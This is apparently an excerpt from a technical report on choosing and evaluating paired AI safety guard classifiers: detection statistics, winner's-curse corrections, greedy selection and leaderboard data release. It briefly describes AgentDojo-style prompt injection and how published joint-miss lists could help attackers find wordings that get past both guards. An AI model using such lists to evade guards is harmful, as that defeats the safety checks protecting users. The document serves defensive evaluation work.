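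Neoh and colleagues describe a procedure that does less testing on weak candidates. It runs all the candidates on a few of the current set's failures, drops any that are clearly behind the leader, and continues with the rest. The work needed for each candidate scales with the inverse square of its distance from the leader, so a candidate 20 points behind takes about a quarter of the work of one 10 points behind. The team sets a tolerance in advance, and the procedure doesn't separate candidates closer than that.

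### Finding more of A's misses

Labelling more prompts makes every comparison more precise, but misses are scarce. Neoh and colleagues point out that the average number of prompts needed to find one failure is one divided by the failure rate. If A misses 15% of unsafe prompts, finding one miss takes about 7 labelled unsafe prompts.

Live traffic is much harder to search because nobody has labelled it and A's misses look like ordinary unflagged prompts. If 1% of traffic is unsafe and A has the same error rates as on the invented benchmark, only about one in 630 unflagged prompts is a miss. Reviewers would have to read about 37,700 of them to find 60 misses (own calculation).

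McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which B and C disagree, so the team can run both candidates on the prompts that A leaves unflagged and send reviewers only those that exactly one candidate flags. With the false-alarm rates from the example, reviewers would label at most about 2,400 prompts instead of 37,700 (own calculation). The team could then tell which candidate catches more of A's misses and how many extra false alarms each adds. It could not calculate conditional recall, because reviewers never see the misses that both candidates leave unflagged.

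Reviewers could also look first at prompts that A scored just below its threshold, where misses are more common. But a candidate that does well on these prompts may do badly on prompts that A scored far below the threshold. The team would need to sample some of those too, and give each one more weight to make up for sampling them less often.

### Reporting an honest figure for the winner

The simplest protection against an inflated result is to choose the pair on one half of the prompts and report its recall on the other half. The second half played no part in the choice, so its figure is right on average. With only 60 misses, this has two costs (own calculation):

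| | Choose and report on all 60 | Choose on 30, report on 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's true conditional recall | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Average overstatement | 5.4 points | 0 |
| Typical error of the reported figure | 7.9 points | about 9 points |

Splitting the 60 misses in half makes the choice slightly worse, because the best candidate is harder to identify reliably from 30 misses. The reported figure is unbiased, but it is usually further from the truth than it would be without the split, because it rests on only 30 prompts. Splitting is sensible with several hundred misses but wasteful with 60.

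A team with few misses can reuse both halves through cross-fitting. It chooses a pair on the first half and scores that pair on the second, then swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two scores. The final choice can still use all 60 misses. The averaged score will be about 1.6 points too low on average, because it describes pairs chosen using only 30 misses, but a slight underestimate does little harm in a safety claim.

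A team can instead keep all the prompts together and subtract an estimate of the overstatement. The resampling method of Xu and colleagues works for pairs if the team adds a column for each pair that records a catch whenever either guard catches the prompt. Xu and colleagues report that the correction cut the typical error of the winner's score from 1.97 to 1.55 points in a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, a preprint, compared six ways of reporting a winner, including cross-fitting and a form of resampling. It found that a correction based on the effective number of independent candidates matched or beat all the others on mean squared error. The comparison covered prompts for small language models, so the best method for guards could differ.

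Whichever method the team uses, it must keep the results for each prompt together, along with the results for other wordings of the same request. Karne therefore resamples whole requests, each with its three wordings. If 60 misses consist of 20 requests in three wordings each, they may provide little more information than 20 independent misses.

### A procedure for choosing the second guard

The steps below assume that guard A stays and that the team can get each candidate's score on every prompt.

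1. Fix the false-positive limit, and use safe prompts from the team's own traffic to tune every pair and every single guard to it. Keep the unsafe prompts out of this step, because each threshold tried on them is in effect another candidate. The best single guard is the baseline that a pair has to beat.
2. Draw up a shortlist from single scores and scores by type of harm. Besides saving work, a short list reduces the winner's curse. With three candidates instead of ten, the 5.4-point overstatement falls to about 3.0 if the spread in true conditional recall stays the same (own calculation).
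3. Run the shortlisted guards on A's misses, record each verdict, and rank the pairs by union recall.
4. Estimate the leader's union recall by splitting, cross-fitting or resampling. Use that figure to decide whether any second guard is worth adding.
5. Compare the leader with each rival on the same prompts, and keep every rival that could plausibly be as good. With two candidates, the mid-p McNemar test is enough. With more, the leader has won several comparisons partly by luck, so separate p-values make its lead look too secure. Multiple comparisons with the best, the method in *The Leaderboard Lottery*, allows for this and needs only per-prompt results.
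6. Choose among the remaining guards by cost, speed or ease of use. Small differences in measured recall are a poor reason to pay more.
7. Test the chosen pair on fresh prompts from the team's own traffic before relying on it. Only one pair enters this test, so its result has no winner's curse.

The last step protects against a larger error than the one luck causes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on safety controls for AI agents, tested Llama Guard 3 on two kinds of violation. The guard flagged 85% of a curated set and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless items. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads, it flagged only 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. Recall fell by 31 points, far more than any overstatement calculated here, but the false-positive rate barely changed, so a team that monitored only false positives would not have noticed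 the drop.

False-alarm rates can change with the traffic too, as they did between Karne's two collections of harmless prompts. Leong found the same with an alarm that monitors the distribution of a classifier's scores instead of single prompts. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of ordinary prompts that included code and creative writing, and fell to 2.6% after recalibration on a representative sample.

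### Adding more than one guard

A team that can run several extra guards could add them one at a time, a method computer scientists call greedy selection. The team starts with A, adds the candidate that catches the most of A's misses, then adds the one that catches the most of what the first two miss, and so on.

It works reasonably well because each addition has diminishing returns. A guard can never add more catches to a larger set than it would have added to a smaller set within it. Suppose that the best possible choice of k extra guards would catch M of A's misses. At any point, those k guards could together supply at least the catches still missing from M, so at least one of them must supply 1/k of that shortfall. The greedy choice does at least as well, and each step therefore leaves at most a share 1 − 1/k of the previous shortfall. After k steps, the greedy set catches at least

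M × [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ].

This is 75% of M for two extra guards and 70% for three, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Neoh and colleagues note that no fast method can guarantee a better share in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

For example, suppose a further guard, E, catches exactly the 30 of A's misses that B doesn't, and C catches 21 of B's 30 and 21 of E's 30. Greedy selection takes C first, for 42 catches. Adding B or E then gains only 9 more, for a total of 51. B and E together would catch all 60, so the greedy pair reaches 85% of the best possible result, above the guaranteed 75%.

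The guarantee is useful only when the team applies it to A's misses. If the team applied it to all unsafe prompts, the guaranteed recall for three guards would be only 70% of the best trio's recall, which is less than A's recall alone.

In their multilingual test, Neoh and colleagues had 89 candidates, each a language model with a particular prompt. They chose groups using 1,482 questions and tested them on another 494:

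| Share of test questions that at least one member answers correctly | 3 members | 7 members |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual scores | 56.2% | 65.2% |
| Greedy selection | 64.3% | 79.3% |
| Best possible group on the test questions | 68.8% | 85.4% |

The five candidates with the highest individual scores were all versions of one model that specialises in Japanese, which explains why picking by individual score did so badly. The winner's curse also inflates the score in the last row, because the best of 113,564 possible trios was chosen on the same questions used to score them. The gap between greedy selection and the best trio anyone could have picked in advance is therefore smaller than it looks.

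With ten candidates, a team doesn't need greedy selection to save computing time, because a computer can quickly check all 45 ways to add two guards to A from per-item results. But comparing 45 sets, instead of ten candidates and then nine, creates more chances for a set to score best by luck, so a fresh test of the winner is even more necessary.

Greedy selection also ignores false alarms, a serious weakness for guards. When guards share a false-positive limit, adding one forces stricter thresholds on the others. A larger set can then catch less than a smaller one, as Karne's full set of seven monitors did, so the guarantee no longer holds. A team should retune the whole set after each addition and stop when the next guard no longer raises recall within the limit.

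## What should a guard leaderboard publish?

Whoever runs a leaderboard has every guard's verdict on every prompt before calculating the averages. Publishing more of that data would let each team work out the results for its own first guard. Suppose that a leaderboard tests 20 guards on the 7,232 prompts in the Artificial Analysis comparison. It could publish results at four levels of detail (own calculation):

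| Published results | What a team can work out | What it still can't | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | Which guard to use first; limits on joint misses | How any pair performs | 40 numbers |
| Joint misses and joint false alarms for every pair | Union recall, false-positive rate and conditional recall of every pair | Results for three guards, for other thresholds or for part of the test set | 380 more |
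| Every guard's verdict on every item | Results for any set of guards on any part of the test set | Results at other thresholds | about 145,000 verdicts |
| Every guard's score on every item | All of these at any threshold | How the guards do on the team's own unsafe prompts | about 145,000 scores |

Pair results are easy to publish. Twenty guards make 190 pairs, and each pair needs a count of the unsafe items both guards miss and a count of the safe items both flag. All 380 counts fit in a 20-by-20 grid, with joint misses above the diagonal and joint false alarms below it. Because Artificial Analysis weights its three datasets equally, it would need one grid for each. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which compares language models two at a time, says that paired comparisons "cannot be directly adopted on leaderboards" because they describe pairs rather than single models.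 A leaderboard would solve this by publishing the grid next to its main table.

A team can't tell from the counts whether C's lead over B as a partner for A could be due to chance, because that depends on how many of A's misses both B and C catch. With per-item verdicts, the team can check this, give more weight to the harms it cares about, and leave out prompts whose labels it disputes.

Only per-item scores let a team reset thresholds so that every pair and every single guard has the same false-positive rate. With these scores, a team can also run the guards on safe prompts from its own traffic, set thresholds there, and apply them to the published scores for unsafe prompts. This gives each pair's recall on the benchmark at a false-positive rate that holds for the team's own users, without the team having to label any unsafe prompts. A leaderboard could set the thresholds itself and publish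 pair results at false-positive rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, but those rates would hold only for the leaderboard's own safe prompts.

A file of 145,000 scores takes up about a megabyte. The leaderboard shouldn't round the scores much, because at four decimal places many of gpt-oss-safeguard's tightly clustered scores would become ties that no threshold could separate. Some leaderboards would also have to change what they record. Artificial Analysis, for example, converts each guard's answer into a safe or unsafe label, so it would need to save the probability behind the answer too.

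### A model row

For the invented example, the entries for A's two possible partners could look like this. The last column also assumes that B is the best single guard at both false-positive rates, and that it misses 34 unsafe prompts when loosened until it raises 36 false alarms and 26 when loosened until it raises 60.

| Pair | Joint misses | Union recall | False-positive rate | Share of A's misses that the partner catches (95% interval) | Best single guard at the same false-positive rate |
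|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 30 of 400 | 92.5% | 6% (36 of 600) | 30 of 60, or 50% (38–62%) | B, 34 misses |
| A with C | 18 of 400 | 95.5% | 10% (60 of 600) | 42 of 60, or 70% (57–80%) | B, 26 misses |

The last column shows how much of the improvement comes from using two guards. A with C misses 42 fewer unsafe prompts than A alone, but only 8 fewer than B alone at the same false-positive rate. A with B misses 4 fewer than B alone.

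A leaderboard should publish the number of misses behind each conditional recall figure, because a strong first guard leaves few misses to test on. If A had missed only 20 prompts and C had caught 14 of them, the share would still be 70%, but the interval would run from 48% to 85% (own calculation). Conditional recall also depends on which guard the team already has. B catches half of A's misses, while A catches only a quarter of B's (10 of 40), so the leaderboard should give conditional recall in both directions for each pair. It should also report the number of pairs compared, so that readers can allow for the winner's curse.

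### How the leaderboard ran each guard

A pair result holds only for the versions and settings that produced it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format for AI test results and shows why these details need to be reported. Two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test were 63.7 and 48.8 because they came from different testing software. The same model can also give different outputs when different companies host it. A guard leaderboard should state the exact version, the host, the testing software and the date, and its operators should rerun a guard's pairs when its maker updates it.

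The prompt matters most for guards that take a written policy. Artificial Analysis prints every prompt it used, which is good practice. It gave ShieldGemma a guideline that covers more than the guard's four standard categories of harm. A team that runs ShieldGemma with its standard guidelines may therefore see different misses, and those misses may overlap differently with those of its first guard.

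The leaderboard should publish each guard's threshold and its original labels, such as "review" or "controversial". *UniGuard* (2026), a paper presenting a small guard, compares it with guards that use different label sets by converting every label to safe or unsafe. This is reasonable for computing F1, but someone choosing a partner for Qwen3Guard needs to know how many joint misses the pair has when "controversial" counts as safe and when it counts as unsafe.

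A leaderboard should publish the results of repeated runs separately. Karne took a majority vote over three runs for gpt-oss-safeguard, but an operator who calls the guard once per prompt gets the result of a single run. Batzner and colleagues' format gives every run its own identifier, so repeated and conflicting results remain visible.

A leaderboard should also have a column for overlap between the test set and each guard's training data. A guard catches prompts it has trained on more easily than new ones, so overlap makes the test understate how often that guard and any other miss the same prompt. For example, WildGuard and WildGuardTest come from the same institute, so readers should know how WildGuard's makers kept training and test prompts apart. When Karne fine-tuned his own guards, he removed training text from the 24 outside benchmarks he tested them on.

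Most AI test results lack such details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one organisation had reported results, so readers usually had nothing to check a score against. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. The audit covers AI models in general, so guard results may be better or worse documented.

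### What benchmarks release now

Guard benchmarks mostly publish results for one guard at a time, sometimes in great detail. Kang and colleagues give more than 150 tables, many of them with F1, recall or false-positive rates by category of harm. On rules drawn from UNESCO, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail catches 23.1% of unsafe items on average and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety catches 4.9%, and neither flags any safe items. Adding Azure to Bedrock could therefore raise recall by 0 to 4.9 points. Publishing the share of unsafe items that both guards catch would let readers calculate the exact gain.

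Some individual researchers release much more. Hu's comparison of four guards reaches the third level, with a verdict for every item. Karne releases every monitor's score on every request, along with a script that reproduces each table. Of the guard comparisons covered here, his comes closest to the fourth level. It is small, but it shows that one researcher can release this much detail.

Several leaderboards for general language models release per-item results, which other researchers have used for new analyses. Kim and colleagues used models' answers to 12,032 questions from one leaderboard and 14,042 from another to study the mistakes models share. Xu and colleagues used per-task results to correct top scores, and they recommend that leaderboards publish such corrections next to the raw ranking, with a range of plausible ranks for each model.

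*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, presents OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models. GuardBench would need to publish only about a quarter as many scores to cover each of its 15 guards on every item (own calculation).

The position paper uses the archive to find faulty test questions. For each question, it calculates the correlation between models' results on that question and their total scores on all the others. A negative correlation means the better models tend to get the question wrong, which may mean the answer key is wrong. The same check on a guard benchmark could find harmless prompts labelled unsafe. It would be less reliable for guards, because the paper had at least 66 models for each test and a guard leaderboard may have only 20. With 20 guards, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about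 0.23 (own calculation).

### Objections to releasing per-item results

Publishing per-item results would give guard makers a new way to tune their products to the test. A maker could look up which prompts a popular guard misses, train on those, and appear to offer an ideal partner for it. Publication adds to this risk mainly for guards that outsiders can't run cheaply, or for test sets that are still private. The test sets behind the Artificial Analysis comparison are already public, and so are many guards. A maker can run Llama Guard 3 on those prompts today and get the same list of misses.

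The position paper argues that openness can also reduce contamination. Developers can filter known test items out of their training data, and outsiders can look for signs that a developer didn't. For example, a guard that does far better on public prompts than on equally hard private ones was probably trained on something close to the public set. But filtering depends on developers' goodwill, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well its proposed safeguards work in practice.

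The second objection is that a leaderboard shouldn't help to spread harmful prompts. Per-item results add to this danger, because an attacker can use a list of joint misses to see which wordings get past both guards. Karne faced a similar problem with his rewritten requests, which a model answers and many monitors miss. He released the requests and scores but withheld the model's answers, arguing that the rewrites contain no harmful information beyond what is already in public benchmarks. That argument addresses the information in the prompts, but not the risk that attackers could use them to get past particular guards. A leaderboard can reduce that risk by publishing scores without the prompt text.

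Licences are a smaller obstacle because they usually cover the prompts, while the scores are the leaderboard's own work. The three datasets used by Artificial Analysis all have open licences, although ToxicChat's excludes commercial use. LMSYS-Chat-1M has stricter terms, so Karne released only the prompts' identifiers, which anyone who has accepted the terms can use to look up the text.

### Ways to release part of the data

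A leaderboard can replace each prompt with a hash, a short code calculated from its text. The same text always gives the same code, so a team can match scores from different leaderboards without seeing the prompts. Hashing doesn't hide a public prompt, since anyone with the dataset can calculate the codes and match them. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but then teams can only match results between leaderboards that share the key. Without the text, a team can't check labels, judge whether the prompts resemble its own traffic, or test a guard that the leaderboard left out. The leaderboard should publish each code with the safe or unsafe label, the type of harm, and a group number that links different wordings of the same request.

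The leaderboard could keep its prompts private for one round of testing and then publish everything. Makers couldn't tune their guards to the prompts during that round, but buyers would have to wait for the per-item scores, and some of the guards may have new versions by then. The leaderboard would also need fresh prompts for every round, and labelled unsafe prompts are expensive to collect. It could still publish the grid of pair counts immediately, since 380 totals reveal very little about individual prompts.

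A leaderboard could host a query service that holds the guards' scores. A team would name two guards and a false-positive limit, and the service would return the pair's joint misses and the best single guard's misses. The prompts would stay private, and the team could get results at any threshold. The service should offer only fixed categories of prompts. If users could define their own, they could compare results for two sets that differ by one prompt and work out the guards' verdicts on that prompt.

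The server doesn't remove the winner's curse, because a team with a fixed first guard can query 19 partners and keep the best. Under the assumptions used earlier for ten candidates and 60 misses, this would overstate the winner's conditional recall by about 6.4 points on average (own calculation). Trying several false-positive limits and categories of harm would increase the overstatement. The server could count a team's queries and correct the result, but a team with several accounts could avoid the count.

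The problem is harder if users can submit new guards and adjust them after each answer. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) studies contests in which people repeatedly test models on the same hidden data. An earlier method, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Hardt's version also adds random noise to the comparison and to the released score. Both methods limit the error in the best score, but they need more data. Halving that limit takes about 8 times as many test items with the Ladder and 5.7 times as many with Hardt's version, compared with 4 times as many when nobody can adapt to earlier answers (own calculation from the growth rates, ignoring logarithmic terms).

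These methods are better suited to running a contest than to helping a buyer choose a guard. A buyer often wants to know whether two partners are almost equally good, so that it can take the cheaper one, but the Ladder releases no score for a pair that fails to beat the leader.

A leaderboard could instead split its private prompts into two halves. Teams could query the first half freely, then ask for a single result on the second half once they have chosen a pair. A vendor could still get results for 20 pairs and advertise only the best, so the leaderboard should publish every result from the second half. It would also have to replace that half from time to time, because guard makers learn a little more about it from each published result.
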